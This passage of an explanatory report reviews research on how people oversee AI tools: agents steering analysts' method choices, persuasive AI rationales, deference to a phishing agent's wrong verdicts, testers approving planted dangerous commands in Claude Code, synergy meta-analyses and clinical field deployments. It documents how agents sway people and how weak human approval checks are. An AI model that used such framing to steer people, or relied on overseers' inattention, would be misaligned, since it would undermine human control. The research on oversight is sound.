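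The agent improved the work in other respects. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site, 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with AI. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. But the comparison was small and not randomised. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), another Chinese news report, says the group without AI consisted of 11 analysts who had chosen to work that way. The percentages would then correspond to six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but people who prefer to work without AI may differ from the others in skill or approach.

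An organisation that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence might therefore get analyses that are more independent but contain more mistakes. It could instead change how the agent presents choices. Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents make the strongest case for each option, or ask for the user's view first. Turner suggests writing project instructions that make the agent point out such choices and explain why the analyst might decide differently. The trial did not test these remedies.

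### How far the result reaches

The trial had only 50 participants, enough to detect an effect of 72 points but too few to show much about who resists it. IT之家 reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate protective effect of experience. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and KIberblick reports that nearly a third had two years or less of experience in analysis.

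The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance prevents researchers from choosing the analysis with the most striking result after seeing the data. Registering late does little to weaken the large result on method, but it is a reason to read less into the uncertain effects on the recommendation. The trial also used a single task with synthetic data.

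Another limit is that the decisions had no right answer, so the 86 percent figure shows that the agent had influence, but not that it made the analyses worse. An analyst who sees two defensible options may sensibly take the suggested one and focus on something else. If each analyst's agent favored a different option, the differences would at least remain visible across analyses.

Ordinary agents do not choose at random, however. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without an assigned position, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. Ten teams that each asked this agent for help could reach the same recommendation and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. A bank that compared ten officers' credit assessments would have the same problem if one agent had chosen the method for every assessment.

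### Doctors with a language model

Researchers can use medical cases to measure whether a generative model improves a decision. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference works. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps.

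The doctors' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the researchers gave the cases directly to GPT-4, it scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Doctors could therefore have access to a model that scored higher than they did and gain almost nothing from it. They may have asked it narrow questions, or kept their own diagnosis when its answer differed.

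That trial tested an early model on doctors with little practice using such models. A 2025 trial had more favourable results. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) had 92 doctors decide how to manage patients, for example what to test or treat next. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. The model alone did about as well as the doctors who used it.

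*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) tested a different way for doctors and a model to work together. Seventy clinicians used a system in which the doctor and the model each gave an assessment, and the system then summarized where the two agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85 percent when the model went first and 82 percent when the doctor did, compared with 75 percent for doctors with conventional resources. The order made no significant difference, as in the skin-picture study by Xu and colleagues. The model alone scored 90 percent, which was not significantly better than doctors using the system in either order.

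Doctors in these trials did better with the model's help, but doctors and model together did not clearly do better than the model alone. This matters if doctors are expected to catch the model's mistakes. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do so more directly in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from a language model on six cases. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors averaged 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the other doctors, even though all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

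As in the mammogram experiment, the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of useful advice. Separating the two would have required a group that received no advice. All four trials used written cases, so the doctors could not question the patient, as in the skin study. Somebody had already picked out the relevant facts, and the model did not have to do that difficult part of diagnosis.

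### Recommendations with and without reasons

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of a model's verdict from the effect of its reasons, which the studies with doctors do not. In a competition for social projects run by MIT Solve, 228 people screened 48 early-stage proposals, making 3,002 decisions. Some screeners worked alone, some saw a recommendation from a language model to pass or reject the proposal, and some saw the same recommendation with a written rationale. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), identifies the model as GPT-4 and the screeners as 72 experts and 156 members of the wider community.

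Screeners who saw AI recommendations were 19 percent more likely to agree with them, especially when the recommendation was to reject. A persuasive rationale that was consistent across the judging criteria increased agreement further. Lane and colleagues think screeners treated a coherent rationale as a sign that the recommendation was correct.

In the 2025 paper, both groups with AI made better decisions than the unaided screeners, but the group that saw rationales did no better than the group that saw bare recommendations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version of the paper in which only the bare recommendations improved decision quality. Neither version found a benefit from adding rationales, but it remains unclear whether people who read them still do better than people with no AI.

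The newer version attributes the problem to fewer "productive overrides", cases in which a person correctly rejects the model's recommendation. Screeners read the rationale instead of checking the proposal, so they turned down more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. Following the model more often helps only if the additional recommendations people follow are mostly right, as they were for the lay people in the skin study.

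The harm from wrong rejections depends on what happens next. Proposals that pass an early screening are normally reviewed again, so passing a weak one takes up some of a later judge's time, while a good one that fails may never get another look. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a software consultancy's summary of the research, notes that a fraud or compliance department might welcome the same shift towards caution. It also says the expert panel had four members. "Quality" in this experiment therefore means agreement with those four people, since nobody knows which of the rejected proposals would have succeeded.

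*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) concludes that the cleanest design for screening is to withhold rationales altogether. It also suggests having the model write the strongest case for each proposal before people score it, to counter their tendency to notice risks more than potential. This could help a lender whose officers see a fluent argument for refusal in every memo. But an officer who has to explain a refusal to an applicant still needs reasons, and she may have to write them herself.

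### Answering instead of admitting doubt

A screener can pass or reject a case, but a person who reviews difficult cases should often look for more information instead. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied this choice in five experiments with 3,132 participants. People answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions on which the AI's advice was wrong.

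Access to the advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to decline to answer, whether they had to ask for it or it appeared on screen automatically. People with access answered more questions, gave correct answers about a third as often as people without AI, and were nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, participants followed the advice less and declined more often, though still far less often than people without AI.

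The drop in accuracy is largely due to the choice of questions, so it is weak evidence about ordinary advice, which is often right. The loss of doubt is more worrying for a referral system. The lender's computer sends a file to an officer because its prediction is uncertain. If the officer also sees a fluent memo, she may decide at once when she should first phone the applicant's largest customer.

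### An agent that orders the queue

An agent can also influence verdicts by selecting which cases people look at. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick them into revealing passwords or opening harmful files). Most such reports are false alarms. In his sample of 93 emails reported by Microsoft employees, 11 were malicious.

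Each of 167 professional security analysts judged 25 emails as malicious or harmless. A control group of 52 saw them in random order, without any AI. Another 56 saw the emails an AI agent had classified as malicious at the top of the list, along with the agent's verdicts, short reasons and a statement of its accuracy. The remaining 59 saw the same order but did not know that an agent had produced it.

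The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict on certain emails and attaching a plausible reason from a similar one. Each queue contained one harmless email labeled malicious and one malicious email labeled harmless. The table compares analysts who saw the agent's verdicts with the control group, whose members did not see them but sometimes gave the same verdict.

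| Agent's verdict | Same verdict from analysts who saw it | Same verdict from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

Analysts did not simply copy the verdict "malicious". They spent 53 percent more time on malicious emails than the control group, and the small differences in the table's first two rows could be due to chance. The verdict "harmless" influenced them much more. They missed 46 percent of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, but would have missed only 17 percent without that verdict.

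Whether this deference was a mistake depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. The agent cleared 20 emails in each queue, 19 of them harmless. Seeing the verdict prevented about four false alarms per queue (19 × 0.21) and added 0.29 missed attacks, so it did more good than harm as long as a missed attack was less than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. Bono's scoring gave analysts four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, which made it reasonable to follow the agent. A company that could lose its customer database to one stolen password might consider a missed attack far more than 14 times as bad.

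Bono instead recommends that analysts not see the emails the agent has cleared, because they add so little when they review them. The product works this way. He calculated the effect by combining the analysts' verdicts on the emails at the front of the queue with the agent's verdicts on the rest. Analysts would find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group, or 3.1 times as many if the agent were less accurate and a larger share of the emails were malicious. In both cases, about 83 percent of the gain came from removing emails from the queue, and the rest came from the agent's verdicts and reasons.

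Analysts cannot catch an attack that the agent misses. If they confirm 88 percent of the attacks they see, the company would stop 88 percent with an agent that made no mistakes, but only about 70 percent with one that recognises 80 percent of attacks. The control group stopped 79 percent. Bono reports that the difference is not statistically significant and infers that the agent's speed does not reduce protection. That inference is too strong, because a trial of this size could miss a loss much larger than three points, his example of a narrow band.

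The control group's results also suggest an option between full review and none. Analysts who didn't see the agent's verdict recognised 83 percent of the attacks that it had wrongly cleared. A company could mix a random sample of cleared emails into the queue without the verdict, which would take little time and reveal how often the agent misses an attack. Showing the verdict matters more here than showing the AI's probability did in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky. In that experiment, the statements referred to people were those on which the AI had low confidence, whereas the phishing agent presented its "harmless" verdicts as 95 percent reliable.

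Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. He excluded 13 participants who scored below 40 percent, but reports that this did not change the overall findings. He also reports unwelcome evidence about deference, which makes his results more credible than a simple productivity claim would be.

### Approving single commands

The lowest decision level is a single action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked with Claude Code and approved or refused the commands it proposed. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester answered. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned approvals.

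Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Auto mode, an automatic check that can replace most user approvals, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused.

By these counts, requiring approval from both a person and the automatic check would have stopped 943 commands instead of the 937 that the check stopped alone, an improvement of about half a percentage point. If the testers' chance of noticing a dangerous command had been unrelated to whether the software caught it, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 that it missed. They caught six, so the dangers the software missed seem to have been harder for people to notice too.

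Testers who saw the planted dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time. Those who saw it after 50 or more other requests refused it about 5 percent of the time, while the automatic check did equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. Fatigue or habit is a plausible explanation for the lower rate, but the testers who got through more than 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

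The catch rates are far below the 50 percent assumed in the earlier cost model, in which approval prompts broke even if one action in 500 was harmful. With the other figures unchanged, prompts would break even at one harmful action in 136 if the catch rate were 13.6 percent, and at one in 50 if it were 5 percent. Few agents would remain in use if one in 50 of their actions were harmful.

The setting probably lowered the catch rate, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command could not harm their own projects. A programmer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read. On the other hand, the planted command was clearly dangerous, while a real one may look routine, such as a deletion that names the wrong folder. Testers who knew they were under evaluation may also have been more careful than usual. The experiment can't show which of these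 opposing biases is larger.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default, where it also told customers that auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption. The post does not include the share of harmless commands that auto mode blocked during the experiment. A check that refused everything would catch 100 percent of dangerous commands, so the catch rate alone cannot show which reviewer is better. The testers' low score would be troubling even without the comparison to auto mode.

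Data from real work show the same pattern. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions.

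### Method, verdict and action compared

The designs differ in what a reviewer could have noticed, which affects how to compare their results.

| Experiment | Decision level | What a careful person could notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herdağdelen and colleagues | Method | A second defensible option | Analysts followed the agent on 86% of decisions |
| Lane and colleagues | Verdict | Strengths or flaws in the proposal | Reasons increased agreement without improving decisions |
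| Bono | Verdict, and which cases people see first | Signs of an attack in the email | Analysts missed 46% of wrongly cleared attacks, against 17% without the agent |
| Anthropic | Single action | A clearly dangerous command | Testers refused 13.6% |

These percentages are not a valid basis for ranking the levels. The 86 percent measures choices between two acceptable options, while the 13.6 percent measures refusals of something nobody should accept. The people, the stakes and the models also differed. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar people to review the same agent's plan, its verdict or its individual commands, and measure the quality of the finished work.

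Still, most testers approved the dangerous command, even though it was the plainest error in any of these experiments. This result does not fit the idea that people defer mainly when an error is hard to see. The command came in a stream of requests that had all been safe to accept, whereas Bono's analysts judged each email separately and scrutinised the ones that the agent called malicious. How often people are asked, and how often "yes" is the right answer, may matter as much as how visible the error is. Anthropic's usage data are consistent with this, since users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3 percent of its requests to run a single action.

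Review at a lower level also cannot make up for missing review at a higher one. If one of the farm analysts had read and approved every command the agent ran, she would have seen correct code for calculating yield per hectare, and nothing in it would have prompted her to ask whether the board cared more about yield per dollar. A second analyst who checked the final recommendation against the estimate would have found that the two agreed. To notice the agent's influence, someone would have had to know that there were two possible measures and review the choice while both were still open.

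## What pooled experiments show about people and AI together

Results on how well people and AI perform together vary between experiments, partly because the experiments use different participants, tasks and tools. A meta-analysis pools many experiments by converting their results to one scale and averaging them, giving more weight to the more precise results. The pooled result depends heavily on what the human-AI pair is compared with.

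### Better than the person, or better than both

Suppose a loan officer working alone decides 70 of 100 applications correctly, an AI working alone gets 85 right, and the officer with the AI's advice gets 80. The officer gets 10 more right with the advice, which is augmentation. There is no synergy, because that requires the pair to beat the better of the two working alone, and the AI alone gets 85. If H, A and P are the scores of the human, the AI and the pair, augmentation means P > H and synergy means P > max(H, A). If the AI had scored only 75, the pair's 80 would have been synergy.

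Augmentation, meaning that people do better with AI than alone, can be easy to achieve. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that in many studies the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so they could improve by copying every answer. That raises the question of why a person should take part, unless ethics or law requires it.

Experiments variously measure accuracy, grades or minutes, so researchers convert each result to a common scale called Hedges' g. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If that spread is 10 points in the lending example, g is 1 for augmentation and −0.5 for synergy. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

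### The same pattern with older and newer tools

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Most of the tools were predictive models, and in over 95 percent of cases a person made the final decision with input from the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled effect sizes from experiments on generative AI only.

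| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of tool | Mostly older, non-generative AI | Generative AI |
| Effect sizes comparing the pair with the person | 370 | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Augmentation (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes that also cover the AI alone | 370 | 171 |
| Synergy (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

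If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with generative AI does better than about 70 percent of people without it. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies that found little or no gain go unpublished.

The two analyses share almost no studies, so the second is nearly an independent replication of the first. Their intervals for synergy overlap, so they don't show that generative AI reduced it. But the newer figures don't continue the rise seen in the older set, where synergy went from −0.56 among papers from 2020 to 0.11 among those from 2023. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, note that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. A better model helps the person, but it also raises the score the pair has to beat.

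Neither average separates out agents that plan and act over many steps, so the comparison of predictive and generative models provides little evidence about the move from generative models to agents.

### What goes with a better result

Both analyses also looked for moderators, features of an experiment associated with larger or smaller effects. Five of the older experiments show how much the results vary.

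| Task | How they worked together | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photos | Person decides after seeing the AI's prediction | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Person decides after seeing the AI's prediction | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Assessing physical therapy patients | Therapist gives feedback on the features the AI uses; AI gives the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
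| Classifying images | AI keeps some images and refers the rest | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Summarising online posts | AI drafts, person edits | 5.8 of 7 | 4.7 of 7 | 5.5 of 7 |

In the 2024 analysis, the result depended most on **whether the person or the AI was better alone**. Together they did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The bird and hotel experiments used the same screen, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI, but only participants in the bird experiment gained enough from the AI to beat both. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

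This favours giving a person the last word on the kinds of case where she is measurably better than the tool. A bank would have to test that on its own files, and again with each new model. It should not rely on how much the tool improves its officers' work, because a large gain over unaided staff can be a sign that the tool would do better without them. In the 2024 pooled results, augmentation was larger when the AI was the stronger partner (0.74) than when the person was (0.40), and generative AI shows the same pattern.

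**Decision and creation tasks** also had different results. When the task was to choose among options or give a number, pairs in the older experiments did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.27). When the task was to produce something open-ended, such as a text, they did better (g = 0.19). That gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't (p = 0.006). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each make the whole decision.

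The kind of task may only be a proxy for how well people and AI perform relative to each other. In the 2026 analysis, generative AI clearly outperformed people on decisions and did about as well as they did on creation. A lender might therefore be wrong to conclude from the kind of task alone that an officer and a model can usefully write a credit memo together, while a second opinion on "approve" or "refuse" adds less.

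**Division of labour** means the person and the AI handle different parts of the task. Only three of the older experiments arranged this in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, too wide to show whether synergy was positive or negative. Among the generative experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031) in those with some division of labour.

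The last three rows of the table show the older experiments with a planned division of work between people and AI. The therapists and the people classifying images were less accurate than the AI, but in both experiments people and AI together did better than the AI alone. The therapists supplied observations and the AI combined them, much as psychiatrists supplied ratings for a scale in the 1941 electroshock study. The image classifier predicted which images a person would classify better and referred those to a person, as in learning to defer. Dividing the work did not help with the summaries, since people wrote better ones from scratch than by editing the AI's drafts.

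Dividing work between people and AI can also fail because of how the AI splits the task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini break difficult questions into subtasks and pass those it was unsure about to people recruited online. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve on questions about whether an AI was behaving deceptively. For the deception questions, the model created subtasks about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the AI was acting suspiciously. Most kinds of question contributed 30 items or fewer, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

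An officer who works only on the subtasks an agent sends her would have the same problem if the agent never asked whether the accounts were genuine. Somebody needs to review the agent's plan for dividing the work before the work starts.

The same study shows how hard it is to choose whether a person or the model should answer each question. GPT-5-mini alone answered 68.9 percent of the questions correctly, and people correctly answered a further 8.9 percent that it got wrong. Perfect choices would therefore have brought accuracy to almost 78 percent. Choosing based on confidence reached only 69.3 percent, because the model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong.

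**Explanations** made almost no difference to synergy in the 2024 analysis (−0.25 with them, −0.21 without). In the 2026 analysis, they were associated with more augmentation (p = 0.002). This fits the earlier experiments in which people followed the AI more often when it gave reasons, since following a mostly correct AI raises a person's score but doesn't help her beat the AI.

People may need to learn which explanations to believe. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases in which participants were never told the right answers. Synergy was negative (−0.31) when people saw explanations without this feedback and positive (0.30) when they had both, although the positive estimate is based on 24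 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

If feedback is the cause, a person who reads an AI's reasons will be most useful in work where she soon learns whether those reasons were right. A fraud analyst might find out within days, but a loan officer can wait years to see whether a borrower defaults.

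### Whether a losing pair means removing the person

The negative average synergy figure doesn't by itself justify taking people out of the process, because it compares the pair with whichever partner did better alone, and in about a third of the 2024 comparisons that was the person. Compared with the AI alone, pairs in the older data did better by 0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62, so removing the person everywhere would probably not have improved the average result. The case for removing people is much stronger for tasks on which the AI is known to be better.

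Results also varied widely around these averages. I², the share of the variation between results that sampling error doesn't explain, was 97.7 percent for synergy in 2024 and 93.8 percent in 2026. For augmentation it was 93.8 and 92.9 percent. On the older decision tasks scored by accuracy, the pair beat both the person alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons (44 percent), so knowing only that a task is of this type does little to predict whether the pair will do better.

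People working with a more accurate AI can outperform it if they can question it. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed results from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o alone 71 percent. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 points, to above GPT-4o's own score. A much weaker model, right 39 percent of the time alone, raised it by 16 points. In a second set of experiments, where people received AI advice but couldn't reply, they did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong.

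Conversation is not a reliable remedy, though. Recchia and colleagues re-examined an earlier success of this kind and found that people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. Participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, which becomes less common as models improve.

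The evidence on synergy with generative AI is also thin, because only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. That test requires a task the AI can finish by itself, so these experiments probably involve self-contained questions more often than work such as phoning an applicant's largest customer. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results shrinks the loss from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004).

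The moderator results should be read with more caution than the averages. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each moderator separately, even though features such as the task and the participants overlap, and did not correct for the number of tests. If ten independent moderators had no effect, there would still be about a 27 percent chance of at least one result as strong as the one for division of labour (p = 0.031). That finding is a weak basis for reorganising a department, but a good reason to run an experiment that randomly assigns how people and AI divide the work.

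AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different family also checked 30. The model agreed with 90 percent of the decisions based on abstracts and 83 percent of those based on full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Even with no errors found in 30 papers, nearly one paper in ten could still contain errors. But people collected the 2024 data by hand and found the same pattern, so extraction mistakes are unlikely to explain it.

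A more basic problem is how the experiments define success. Suppose the AI alone makes 15 errors in 100 loans, one of which is a fraud that costs as much as 20 ordinary errors, while a person and the AI together make 20 ordinary errors. The AI alone is more accurate, but its errors cost as much as 34 ordinary ones. Vaccaro and colleagues wrote in 2024 that people may be worth keeping if they reduce rare but very costly errors. The bank would have to check that its people do reduce them, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command.

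Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object to using synergy as a stand-alone standard. Two poor performers can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, and a better overall score can hide more errors for one group of applicants. The measure also leaves out the time and effort that cooperation takes. They would treat a record of synergy as one piece of evidence that a process is reliable, alongside others such as whether its performance holds up after a software update.

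The scores don't measure accountability either. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (2026) lists as a weakness of AI that it "cannot bear responsibility". That is a reason to have a person answer for the result, but that person need not review every case. A manager can answer for the lending rules and for the decision to let software apply them.

The pooled results do not establish how working with AI affects what people learn or retain over the years. This matters when a choice is hard to reverse. If a bank removes its loan officers because the AI currently scores higher, it may later have nobody who can assess a loan well enough to notice that the AI has got worse.

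## Field studies in medicine, courts and child welfare

Unlike most of the pooled experiments, field studies follow people who use a tool in their ordinary jobs, where mistakes can hurt people and habits have time to form. But researchers often cannot randomise who gets the tool, and in some settings nobody learns what the right decision would have been.

| Setting | What the software does | Decision level affected | Who can intervene |
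|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, Sweden | Sets how many radiologists read a mammogram | Method | At least one radiologist, on every mammogram |
| Diabetic eye screening, United States | Reports whether the patient needs a specialist | Verdict | A specialist, but only after a positive result |
| Prescription renewals, Utah | Approves a renewal or refers it to a doctor | Verdict, later also the action | A doctor, before or after the renewal; the pharmacist and the patient |
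| Bail hearings, United States | Recommends release or stricter conditions | Verdict, as advice | The judge |
| Child abuse hotline, Pennsylvania | Scores the risk to the child | Verdict, as advice | The call screener, with a supervisor for the highest scores |
| Colonoscopy, Poland | Marks possible growths on the video | Verdict, as advice | The endoscopist |

### Deciding how many radiologists look

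Sweden's breast screening programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI, a trial with about 106,000 women, compared this with using software to decide which mammograms needed a second reading. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

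*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening, either before the next screening or within two years of the last. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives the detection and workload figures.

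| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | – | 44% lower |

A hundred mammograms normally take 200 readings, two for each. The 44 percent cut in workload leaves 112, so the software called for a second reader on roughly one mammogram in eight.

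Lund University's trial of AI-supported breast cancer screening mainly tested whether it produced at most 20 percent more interval cancers than standard reading. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading passed narrowly. The university's press release, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, announces fewer missed cancers on the basis of these counts, but the difference of 11 could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

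The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but about two thirds of it came from the extra cancers found at screening and the rest from the drop in interval cancers. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.21. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about as much as screening detections rose. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have surfaced later, and some perhaps never. The expert panel sees a sign of real benefit in the fact that most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up is needed to show how many women benefited from the earlier diagnosis.

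The extra detection did not require calling back many more women. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives interim results in which clinics recalled 2.2 percent of women with AI support and 2.0 percent without it, with a false-positive rate of 1.5 percent in both groups. Wrong suggestions badly misled radiologists in the laboratory, but any such harm in MASAI was too small to cancel the overall gain. The trial can't show whether the gain came from the marks on the images or from how the software distributed the second readings, because the women in the AI group got both.

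A hospital that wants independent human judgment could have radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study by Dembrower and colleagues in which two radiologists did this. If the AI's risk score exceeded a set level, the mammogram went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the AI from influencing their readings, but it adds work, whereas MASAI's rule reduced it.

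Under MASAI's rule, a score of 10 means two readers, and a software update can change who gets the second reader even if the rule stays the same. In the comparison of versions, the one that MASAI used gave a 10 to 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening, and a newer one gave it to 93.5 percent. Both gave it to only about 45 percent of interval cancers, which screening had not found, so more than half of those would have gone to a single reader under either version. When a clinic keeps the rule through an update, somebody at the method level ought to check the effect.

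### A device that gives the result itself

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed a device called IDx-DR to screen for this damage without a doctor interpreting the images. A clinic worker photographs the eyes, and the device rejects images it can't use. If it detects more than mild disease, it recommends seeing a specialist. Otherwise, it recommends another test in 12 months.

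Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the device in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. Among 819 patients, it detected 87.2 percent of those with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 90.7 percent of the others. If 240 of every 1,000 patients had more than mild retinopathy, close to the proportion in the trial, the device would refer 209 of them to a specialist and wrongly clear 31. It would also refer about 71 other patients unnecessarily.

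The specialist examines everyone with a positive result and will send the 71 people with false positives home. No one checks the images of the 31 people with false negatives, who will hear nothing more until next year's test. A clinic could find some of them by having a specialist grade a random sample of negatives, much as a company could mix cleared emails back into a security analyst's queue.

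Whether 31 misses are acceptable depends on what would have happened without the device. Many people with diabetes never go to an eye specialist. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with 164 young patients. Everyone offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22 percent of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination. A device that detects 87 percent of cases and tests everyone finds far more cases than a perfect doctor who sees a fifth of the patients. But neither trial followed patients long enough to measure whether the device saved their sight. Abràmoff also founded the company that makes it.

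Handing doubtful cases to a person can also go badly. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede and colleagues (2020) watched nurses in Thailand use a Google system. It rejected 21 percent of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because the room was too bright. Patients then had to travel to a specialist, even when the nurse could see that the eye looked healthy, because nurses were not permitted to act on their own judgment.

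### Relaxing review in stages

Utah is testing whether doctors can check an AI system closely at first and less as evidence accumulates. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic use a system of AI agents to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The agreement covers about 190 drugs, including blood thinners and antidepressants but no controlled substances. The system cannot prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

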